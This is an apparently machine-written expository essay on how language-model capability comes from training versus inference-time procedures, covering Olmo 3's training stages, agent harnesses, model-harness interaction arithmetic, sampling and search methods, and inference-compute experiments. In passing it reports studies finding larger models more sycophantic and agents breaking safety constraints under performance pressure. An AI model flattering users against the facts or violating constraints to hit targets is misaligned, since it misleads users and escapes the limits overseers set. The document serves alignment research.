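# Training-time and inference-time sources of AI capability, and what outside researchers can study

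## How a language-model system gets its abilities, and who can examine it

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and produces a plausible continuation, one fragment at a time. Chatbots and coding assistants are systems that companies build around such models. What one of these systems can do depends partly on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It also depends on how long people let the trained model run, how many answers they draw from it, and what software they put around it. The companies with the most capable models control all of this. Outside researchers see much less, and it remains unsettled how much of the important work on AI safety they can still do.

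### Training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is convenient to follow from start to finish because the institute published the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The numbers below are for the larger model.

Before training starts, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between those units (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, without anyone writing facts or rules into them by hand.

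Pre-training for Olmo 3 covered 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code, and took about 45 days on 512 and later 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs). The developers then trained the model on a smaller selection richer in maths, code and question-answering, in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, and merged the results. This "midtraining" raised the model's average on a group of maths tests from 48.4 to 69.7. A further stage on long documents extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000. During this stage, the maths average fell to 61.4. All of these stages change the same 32 billion numbers, so improving one ability can weaken another.

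This work produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but has had little training in answering questions, so post-training provides it. Ettinger and colleagues first fine-tuned Olmo 3 on worked examples with the reasoning written out. They then gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from a strong model and a worse one from a much weaker model, and adjusted the weights to favour the better answer.

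Reinforcement learning, the last stage, trains the model on its own answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of developing Olmo 3, divides this stage into two jobs. A generator produces answers with the current weights, and a trainer updates the weights based on the answers' scores. For each problem the generator produces a group of G answers, and a program called a verifier gives each one a reward r, such as 1 if a maths answer matches the known solution and 0 if not. Each answer then gets an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average: A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G). If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The trainer shifts the weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. If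 the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group gives no basis for updating the weights. Ettinger and colleagues discarded such groups. Most of the hardware in this stage ran the model, with 20 machines generating answers and 8 updating the weights.

The scores after each stage of post-training show where the gains fell:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning | After 21 more days of it |
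|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Maths and instruction-following improved a good deal, while knowledge barely changed and factual recall ended slightly lower. The jump on IFBench is weaker evidence of improvement because the reinforcement-learning prompts included constraints from that benchmark's training set.

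The whole process, up to the first reinforcement-learning version, took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading commercial system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Running the model

Using a trained model is called inference, and the weights normally stay fixed throughout. The model takes the tokens in its context window and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of this randomness, a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, so Ettinger and colleagues averaged the AIME 2024 results over 32 attempts.

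*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as a machine for continuing text, in which everything depends on the context window. Information that is not in the weights, such as the contents of a user's files or the result of an earlier step, can affect the next token only if it is in the window.

A model's context includes its own earlier output. A reasoning model produces a long "chain of thought" before its final answer, and each token of it becomes context for the tokens after it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of two systems answering a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and defends it. The reasoning system lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possible answers before it settles on the coffee bean.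 The extra text takes computation every time someone uses the model. Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

A model on its own can only output text. To act on anything, it needs a harness, which many sources call a scaffold. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external execution system around a model, meaning the software that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where its state is stored and when it stops. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents the main loop of one harness. Suppose the task is to fix a faulty program. The harness assembles a context from its standing instructions, the task and the history so far, and sends it to the model. If the model's output is a tool request, such as a request to run the program's tests, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context. If the context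 now exceeds a set length, the harness replaces the old history with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. It then calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer instead of another tool request.

*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop as the essential part, because a system without one answers once and stops. Most harnesses also have a memory, which can be as simple as a folder of text files that the harness loads into the context in a later session. Some have a verifier that checks whether the task is done before the harness accepts the model's answer.

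Engineers often design a harness around the weaknesses of a particular model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the company's engineers added context resets to the harness. The paper warns that such assumptions about a model can become outdated as models improve. Performance therefore depends on both the model and the harness, but a score for "the model" usually doesn't show which harness was used.

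### Three ways to reach a model

Most people use the strongest models through a service. Researchers and developers usually use an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send text to the company's machines and receive the model's output. They can write their own prompts and build their own harness, but they don't have the weights, and they can lose access. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, reports that in 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline under an export-control order. Anyone running an experiment on them would have had to stop.

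The second route is to download the weights, if the developer has released them. Outside researchers can then run the model on their own hardware, examine its internal activity and train it further, and the developer cannot recall it. The weights alone do not include the model's training history. For example, Qwen 3 32B, the open-weight model closest to Olmo 3 in size and performance, was released without its base model, so outside researchers cannot measure what post-training added to it.

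Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers need the data, code and intermediate versions (checkpoints) of a model as well as its final weights. Ai2 publishes these materials, so it has an interest in making this argument, but its examples are concrete. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress. They could not have traced this from the final weights alone.

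The remaining way to examine a system is to work at the company that developed it. Staff can have access to training data, unfinished versions, failed experiments, and systems that the company uses internally but never releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know least about these internally deployed systems.

### Why access matters for alignment research

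Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of it concerns models that do not exist yet, so researchers must ask whether findings on current models will hold for more capable ones. They usually test this by varying capability and looking for a trend, which is easiest to do by comparing models of different sizes from one family.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) groups published trends by type of risk and finds that some risks rise with model size while others fall. In several studies, larger models were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user against the facts. Models trained on human feedback became harder to provoke into harmful output as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion weights. In one family of vision models, errors from language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% as size increased, while visual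 sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Most of the comparisons cover only two to five sizes. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measures whether agents break safety constraints under pressure to hit a performance target. It compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two families, gpt-oss and Qwen3.6, and the two families diverged sharply.

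A trend that fits small models well can underestimate the effort needed to control risk in large ones. Canale models the effort needed to keep risk r below a fixed limit as B_r(N) = a_r N^(α_r), where N is the model's capability. If the exponent α_r is below 1, effort grows more slowly than capability, and if it is above 1, effort grows faster. When several risks are added together, the slope of the total on a logarithmic plot is an average of the separate exponents, each weighted by its share of the total effort. As N rises, the risks with the largest exponents take up more of the total, so the slope becomes steeper than a line fitted to small models predicts. In Canale's toy model, a fit to the observed sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, while the largest exponent among the risks that developers correct is 1.15. Canale chose those numbers for illustration, and the proof assumes that each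 exponent stays fixed.

A new mechanism can break that assumption, and comparing models of different sizes would not reveal it. Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, also came in a 32-billion-weight version, trained on slightly more text than Olmo 3. Its instruction-tuned model scored 0.9 on AIME 2025, while the final Olmo 3 reasoning model of the same size scored 78.1. The improvement came from better data, a new training recipe and long chains of thought at the time of use. Training larger and larger Olmo 2 models would not have isolated the effect of these changes. Something similar happened across the field. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra computation at inference did little for earlier models, and that reinforcement learning made later ones much more responsive to it. The *International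 AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and computation at the time of use, rather than from model size alone.

Researchers may be able to study a new mechanism early, in small models, before it matters in large ones. Olmo 3 gives this some support, because its developers worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-weight model. But very small models perform at chance on many maths and coding tests, so the team had to measure the probability a model assigned to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. Researchers must also know the mechanism exists, which is a harder condition to meet. If a laboratory finds a better way to train models and does not publish it, outsiders have nothing to reproduce in a small model.

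Inference-time methods look more promising for outsiders because they need no large training run. In December 2023, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* surveyed techniques such as tool use, prompting, scaffolding and choosing among several answers. It estimated that these techniques typically improved benchmark results as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in pre-training computation would. Their one-time cost was less than a tenth of the cost of pre-training, and often less than a thousandth, though some made each use up to about 100 times more expensive. Goemans and colleagues add that a scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it. Both works include some methods that change the model's weights, so their figures and claims do not describe inference-time methods alone.

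From observations like these one can build an argument that secrecy about training leaves outside researchers with plenty to do. It has four premises:

1. Capability mechanisms divide into training-time mechanisms, which work by changing the weights, and inference-time mechanisms, which leave the weights alone and change how the model is run.
2. Outside researchers can rebuild the inference-time mechanisms, on open-weight models or through public APIs.
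3. What they learn on the models they can reach holds for frontier systems.
4. Inference-time mechanisms will supply a large share of future capability gains.

Outside researchers can therefore keep studying much of what matters for the safety of more capable systems, even if the leading laboratories stop publishing how they train their models.

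## Telling training-time from inference-time mechanisms

Under the first premise, a mechanism is training-time if it changes the model's weights and inference-time if it doesn't. New prompts, new tools, more answers per question and different stopping rules are therefore all inference-time mechanisms. The classification doesn't depend on when a change is made or how much effort it takes, so fine-tuning a downloaded model for an afternoon counts as training-time, while a year of engineering on a harness is still inference-time.

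To apply the rule, one has to know where the model ends and the procedure begins. In *MedicalHarness*, a study of AI agents on medical tasks (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), the model enters the loop only to assign a probability to each possible response to the context. The harness handles everything else, and it includes any call that asks the same model to summarise old history. A full inference-time procedure consists of a harness in this sense, the sampling settings and the token limits.

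### Four scores instead of two

Suppose a company releases a new model and a new harness together, and publishes one score for the old pair and one for the new. Finding out which change caused the difference takes four scores, one for each combination of model and harness. Call the old and new models M0 and M1, the old and new harnesses H0 and H1, and the score of a pair S(M, H). The scores below are invented.

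| Invented scores (% of tasks solved) | Old procedure (H0) | New procedure (H1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights (M0) | 20 | 30 |
| New weights (M1) | 35 | 80 |

The new weights alone add 15 points, and the new procedure alone adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, the new pair would score 45. It scores 80, and the extra 35 points are the interaction:

S(M1,H1) − S(M1,H0) − S(M0,H1) + S(M0,H0) = 80 − 35 − 30 + 20 = 35

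With an interaction this large, nobody can say which kind of mechanism caused the 60-point gain. Installing the new weights first adds 15 points, and the new procedure then adds 45. In the reverse order, the procedure adds 10 points and the weights add 50. Removing each change separately does not settle the matter either, because the score falls by 50 points without the new weights and by 45 without the new procedure, a total of 95 points for a gain of 60. Averaging the two orders gives 32.5 points to the weights and 27.5 to the procedure, but that is a convention for sharing credit. If the interaction were zero, both orders would give the same figures. A negative interaction means that the two changes partly do the same job, as when a harness compensates for a weakness that later training removes.

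*CoTrace* (2026) describes a system that alternates between improving a small model's harness and its weights, and credits each gain to whichever it has just changed. The system tests each new harness with the current weights, then tests each new set of weights with the harness it has just adopted. In one run, the number of solved tasks rose from 78 to 88 out of 102, with four of the ten-task gain credited to the harness and six to the weights. The paper calls such gains "cleanly attributable", and each is a real measured difference. But because the weights always come second within a round, they are credited with the whole interaction between the two changes. Applied to the invented scores, the same rule would credit the procedure with 10 points and the weights with 50.

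Premise 1 therefore holds for changes but not always for gains. A change either alters the weights or doesn't, but a gain can depend on both the new weights and the new procedure, making the mechanism a combined one. In the invented case, an outside researcher who rebuilt the new procedure on old weights would see only 10 of the 60 points.

The interaction is also harder to measure than the scores it combines. If the errors in the four scores are independent and about equal, its standard error is twice that of a single score. On 100 tasks with a success rate near 50%, that is roughly 10 percentage points instead of 5, although running the same tasks in all four cells usually reduces it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one scaffold tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on simulated retail customer service. But each combination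 of model and scaffold had only one attempt at each of 15 tasks, and the gap under a plain tool-calling scaffold was a single task, so the tripling could easily be chance.

Limits on the scoring scale can also distort the measured interaction. If each change alone raised a score from 20 to 70 on a 100-point scale, adding the gains would predict 120. The combined score could not exceed 100, so the interaction would be −20 or lower however well the changes worked together.

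Finally, "the new weights" may differ depending on the harness used in training. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained agents on simulated household chores under three harnesses. The sparsest gave a one-line description of each tool. The middle one also listed the tools available at each step, and the richest added fuller descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying. Agents that trained with a sparse harness and received the rich one only afterwards did worse than agents that had the rich one during training. A researcher who tests the rich harness only on weights trained with a sparse one would therefore miss part of the combined effect of training and harness.

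### Interactions between real models and harnesses

Several larger studies have crossed models with harnesses, and the same arithmetic applies to them. They mostly compare different models rather than the old and new weights of one model, so their "model" effects include differences in size and design as well as training.

A harness can have a large effect on scores without any interaction between harness and model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, an agent leaderboard, under two scaffolds, SWE-Agent and HAL Generalist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the first and 34% with the second, and GPT-5 Medium scored 46% and 12%. Both dropped 34 points, so Claude leads by 22 points under either scaffold and the interaction is zero. A third model, o4-mini, dropped nearly 48 points, so comparing it with either of the others gives an interaction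 of about 14 points.

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five harnesses, on 107 medical tasks with three runs each. They split the average score y of model m under harness h in run σ into parts:

y_mhσ = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhσ

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is the model's average difference from it, and β_h is the harness's. The interaction γ_mh is the part of the pair's average score that those three terms don't explain, and ε_mhσ is the variation between runs. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%.

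An interaction share of 12% may reflect a large joint gain, because shares of variance understate such gains. For the invented scores above, the same formula gives the interaction only 14% of the variance, although it supplied 35 of the 60 points. This happens because α_m averages each model's score over both procedures, which credits the new weights with part of what they achieve only with the new procedure. Variance shares are useful for studying how much leaderboard scores vary, but the four separate scores are more informative about what an outsider loses by lacking the new weights.

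Some of the harness effect also comes from whether agents finish a task, more than from whether they solve it. On two of the four kinds of task, Wang and colleagues could compare how often agents produced any answer with how well they scored on questions they answered under every harness. In nine of ten comparisons, the harness changed the answer rate more than the score. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same interaction formula to "valid completion", meaning that the agent stopped normally and submitted something gradable, right or wrong. The deviations for particular pairs changed sign from one benchmark to another, so a pair that is well matched for one kind of work may be poorly matched for another.

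Some of the interaction between models and harnesses is real. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models and seven harnesses on 274 tasks. It selected harnesses using some of the tasks and tested those choices on the rest. In all 20 repetitions, choosing a separate harness for each model earned full credit on more of the held-out tasks than using one harness for all models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds only a small model–scaffold component in pooled leaderboard results, but most scaffolds in its data appear on only one benchmark, so it has less evidence about the interaction. The controlled experiments that cross models with harnesses deserve more weight here, though none of them measures how large the interaction is between successive versions of a leading commercial model.

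### Two published classifications

Epoch AI's 2023 survey, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, sorts what it calls "post-training enhancements" into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data generation. Since a gain in maths and a gain in factual recall have no common unit, the survey converts both into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have to multiply training computation to get the same improvement without the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

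1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with computation C.
2. Measure its performance p* with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Chain-of-thought prompting is a simple example. On two sets of maths problems, Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights and a chain-of-thought prompt beat PaLM with 540 billion weights and an ordinary prompt. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger model had used about nine times as much training computation. On these problems, the prompt therefore helped at least as much as a roughly ninefold increase in training computation, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 or more.

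The survey also estimates what each technique costs to set up, which shows where it involves training:

| Category | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost (share of pre-training) | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation | About 0.1% | Weights and procedure |
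| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | Procedure |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | Procedure |
| Solution choice | A trained verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | A second model's weights, and procedure |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | About 10% | Weights |

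Eleven of the 16 entries in the survey's summary table require training. One of them, the verifier, is hard to classify because the model that writes the answers keeps its weights while developers train a second model to judge them. The verifier needs both the trained judge and a procedure that generates many answers, so it belongs with the combined mechanisms. Taking the most common of many answers requires no trained judge, so it is purely inference-time.

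A category that sounds like inference can consist mostly of training. The survey lists six improvements to AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, under solution choice. In tests of the one-billion-weight version with 1,000 candidate programs per problem, the first five, which the survey describes as changes to fine-tuning, raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.4%. The sixth, which groups candidates by behaviour to choose among them, left the share at 12.2%.

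Compute-equivalent gain measures a whole package, so it does not separate the contribution of the weights from that of the procedure. It has other weaknesses, most of which Epoch AI points out. The 540-billion-weight PaLM had trained on too little text for its size, which makes the gain from chain-of-thought prompting look larger, and Epoch AI found smaller gains with newer models. If more training would barely help on some test, the estimated gain becomes enormous. One estimation method gave 1,200,000 for fine-tuning plus majority voting on competition maths. And if an agent does something that no bare model can do, such as running a chemistry experiment, the ratio has no meaning.

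*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later found similar problems in experiments on training algorithms. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. In a separate test, several improvements together gave a gain of 7.9, while multiplying their individual gains predicted 21.7. So a compute-equivalent gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one, and individual gains cannot simply be multiplied.

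Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) divided capability gains differently in June 2026. They focus on what a developer can discover by testing a model before release. They attribute gains from pre-training and standard post-training to the model and call the rest "non-model gains". Inference gain comes from using more computation at the time of use. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and other custom additions. Asset gain comes from things the developer does not have, such as classified data or specialised military hardware.

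Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow use as systems gain, though it changes the weights. They therefore separate a developer's standard work from what others add later, so the same operation on the same weights could fall in different categories depending on whether a laboratory or its customer performed it. Asset gain can also occur with or without a change to the weights. A secret document raises capability at inference time when it is placed in the context window, and through the weights when it is used for fine-tuning. To show how large asset gain might be, Goemans and colleagues cite a thousandfold compute-equivalent gain from specialised data, a figure from Epoch AI's survey, where the data techniques work by fine-tuning. Epoch AI lists training a model to follow instructions as an enhancement, but Goemans and colleagues presumably treat it as part of the model, since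 every developer now does it.

Their dividing line makes sense for regulators, who need to know what testing before release will miss. The weights criterion is more useful for deciding what outsiders can study because it reflects the access they need: they can change the procedure through a text-only API, but not the weights. The criterion does not indicate cost, however. Fine-tuning is often cheap, so training-time mechanisms can still be within outsiders' means when a suitable open-weight model exists.

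### Cases near the line

**Tool use.** A developer can use an inference-time mechanism to give a fixed model a calculator, by describing the calculator in the prompt and having the harness run the calls the model writes. Toolformer fine-tunes the model to write such calls, but a harness must still run them, so the result depends on both the training and the harness.

Experiments can measure how much of a model's trained tool use depends on a particular harness. *SKT* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on records of agents using tools and written skills. Under a harness called DeepAgents, the original model scored 4.94, a version trained on records from another harness, OpenCode, scored 9.29, and a version trained on DeepAgents records scored 13.62. Training on records from the other harness therefore produced about half the gain. A mismatch can also waste tokens. Wang and colleagues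 tested a harness in which a model had to search for a tool and then call it through a special command. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept calling the tools directly by name, as most interfaces allow, and the harness rejected such calls in 95 of 96 runs of one set of tasks. The model used three times as many tokens for the same score.

**Test-time training** changes a model's weights while someone is using the system. Given a puzzle with a few worked examples, the software might create variations of the examples, train the model on them for a few steps, produce an answer and then restore the original weights. Because it works by changing the weights, it is a training-time mechanism, even though it happens after deployment and the change may not last. Classifying it this way is useful to outsiders because they can attempt it on an open-weight model but not through an API that only returns text. Test-time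 training complicates the four-score design because each puzzle produces a new set of weights, so there is no single M1. A fair comparison would run the system with and without the training step, and let the fixed model use the same extra computation for something else, such as more attempts.

Goemans and colleagues define **continual learning** as a model's ability to keep acquiring and using knowledge throughout its life. They note that it typically requires changing the weights, and that learning new tasks this way often damages old skills, which is why current language models stay largely fixed after release. They list it among possible future non-model gains. Under the weights criterion, continual learning that updates the weights is training-time, no matter who does it or how late. But the term describes a result, and a system can achieve some of that result without updating its weights.

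Epoch AI describes two early systems that store what they learn outside the model's weights. Reflexion has a model write down how it could have done better and puts the note in the prompt for its next attempt. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves working programs to a library and builds later programs from them. Both systems learn from experience in the ordinary sense, but the weights don't change, so the mechanism is inference-time.

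Researchers can check where such learning is stored by attaching it to a different model. *MemoHarness* (2026) developed a harness through experience with GPT-5.3-Codex, then gave it, unchanged, to six other models. All six improved on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 3.8 to 23.3 percentage points. In *TTHE* (2026), a harness that evolved with a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5.5's score on a batch of database questions from 36% to 68%. That gain probably overstates how well the learning generalises, because the harness had evolved on the same batch. In both cases, what the system learned can be copied as text and code, unlike knowledge in a closed model's weights. Retrieval systems can combine training-time and inference-time mechanisms. RETRO, another of Epoch AI's examples, looks up passages in an external database, but its developers had to fine-tune the model to use them.

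**Long chains of thought** are the hardest case to classify. When reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason at length, the harness may still send a question and wait for the model to stop, just as it did before. Only the weights have changed, so the mechanism is training-time. But cutting the reasoning short largely removes the gain, and Goemans and colleagues treat the benefit of longer reasoning as inference gain. Researchers dispute whether this training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, but in either case it acts through the weights.

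The classification depends on how the old procedure is defined. If H0 sets no token limit, S(M1,H0) already includes the long reasoning, and the whole gain is attributed to the weights. If H0 stops every answer after 500 tokens and H1 allows 50,000, much of the same gain will probably appear as interaction. A study of reasoning models therefore has to state the token limits and test both sets of weights under each. It should also test the old weights with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, since in 2022 that was purely a prompting technique. Within the same year, other researchers had begun fine-tuning models on chains of thought the models had generated, which moved part of the technique from the prompt into the weights.

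## What inference-time procedures add when the weights stay fixed

When the weights are fixed, a procedure can still raise a system's score by giving the model more attempts, letting it build on partial work, or putting useful information into its context. These methods require computation each time someone uses the system. The gain varies enormously between tasks, and researchers disagree about how much the harness matters compared with the choice of model.

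### Drawing many answers and choosing one

Repeated sampling is the simplest procedure. Software sends the same question to the model k times, with fresh randomness each time, and then selects one of the answers. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and therefore wrong with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one is correct is

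pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the chance of at least one success (pass@100) is about 87%. A 50% chance of success takes 35 attempts, and a 95% chance takes 149. Returns diminish because a new attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed.

The formula applies to a single problem, and putting a benchmark's average success rate into it gives too high a figure if some problems are harder than others. If half the problems have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0, the average for one attempt is still 2%, but pass@100 averages about 49% because no number of attempts solves the second half. The attempts may also not be independent. An agent that edits files needs a fresh copy for each attempt, or mistakes in one will affect the next.

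A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is correct. In the example with p = 0.02, a batch of 100 answers contains two correct ones on average, and a user who picks one at random is still right 2% of the time. Taking the most common answer works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives the same wrong answer 10% of the time, that answer will usually be the most common, and drawing more samples makes this more likely.

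A verifier does better if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 29% chance of being correct. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but doesn't change that 29%. If the verifier accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, the figure would rise to 95%. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that an imperfect verifier limits accuracy however much computation is available, since resampling cannot lower its false positive rate. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful for work that a computer can check, such as formal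 proofs or programs with thorough tests. It is also useful to an attacker who can try each attempt and see whether it works.

### Searching through partial solutions

Tree search selects among partial solutions before an answer is complete. The software prompts the model for several possible next steps, rates the resulting partial solutions, and continues from the most promising one. If that branch goes badly, the software returns to an earlier point and tries another. The ratings can come from the model itself, from running a half-finished program, or from a second model trained to judge partial solutions.

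In a hypothetical ten-step problem, a model gets each step right 70% of the time, so a complete answer is correct with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. Sampling eight complete answers and checking them perfectly would solve the problem about 20% of the time. A search could instead sample eight candidates for each step, for the same total number of steps. At least one of the eight is nearly always right, so a search with a perfect judge of steps would solve the problem almost every time. If the judge picks a correct step 90% of the time, the success rate is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Small errors in judging accumulate over a long solution, although backtracking can repair some of them.

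Search also requires a way to return to an earlier state. This is easy in a proof or a simulated computer, but an agent cannot undo an email it has already sent.

### Tools and long histories

In the tool-using loop described earlier, the results of the model's actions become part of its next context, so it has more information at each step even though its weights stay the same. For example, a model that cannot tell from the code alone why a program fails can run it, read the error message and try a correction.

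Some harnesses handle so much of a task that the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard harness automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also rewarded the format of the submission, whether or not the records were right. When the researchers left retries, duplicates and submission to the model and compared its records with the true ones, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. The weakest models may have failed partly because of errors in copying out the records, so the spread does not measure judgement alone. A harness like the original one helps users, but much of that benefit comes from ordinary programming.

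Long tasks also need context management. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of context management by switching off compaction in an otherwise unchanged harness, with each request to the model limited to 65,536 tokens. On hospital administration tasks in a web browser, the history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 runs with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its success rate fell from 44% to 5%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 18% to 1%. On questions about long patient histories, removing compaction lowered Qwen's score by 12 points. GPT-OSS scored 6 points higher without it, but that increase was not much larger than the variation between runs.

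These effects depend on the tight limit. At the models' normal context lengths, compaction occurred in only 2–5% of runs under the commercial and open-source harnesses in the study, so it can explain little of the difference between the harnesses. The effect of planning depended on the model. When the harness stopped showing GPT-OSS an up-to-date plan at every turn, its median browser run shrank from 176.5 turns to 63 and its success rate fell by 18 points. Qwen's success rate on the same tasks did not clearly change. A procedure helps when it removes whatever is stopping a particular model on a particular task, so there is no standard gain from adding planning or memory.

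### What larger token budgets buy

The most systematic evidence on inference compute comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks. All six models used the same harness, a simple tool loop that compacted the history at 130,000 tokens and allowed up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and stopped at the first correct one. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it reported the score. In the other condition, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Each model attempted each task five times per condition.

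The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the level published evaluations typically use to the largest in the experiment. Where published budgets vary, the comparison starts from the highest published budget. The last column combines both conditions and shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain with feedback (points) | Gain without feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
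|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

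McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond typical budgets, but the last column shows a difference between them. On TerminalBench, the budget grew by only about a third, and the score was still rising nearly as fast per tenfold increase as on FrontierMath. That rate is approximate because the starting budget was roughly converted from a time limit. Extra tokens raised scores much less on SWE-Bench Pro, and barely at all on HealthBench, even though its budget grew more than 600-fold. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly around their averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

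To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

A model counted as having levelled off if its score rose by less than one point per tenfold increase, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points from the final doubling. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, and all six had levelled off on HealthBench within the typical 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones.

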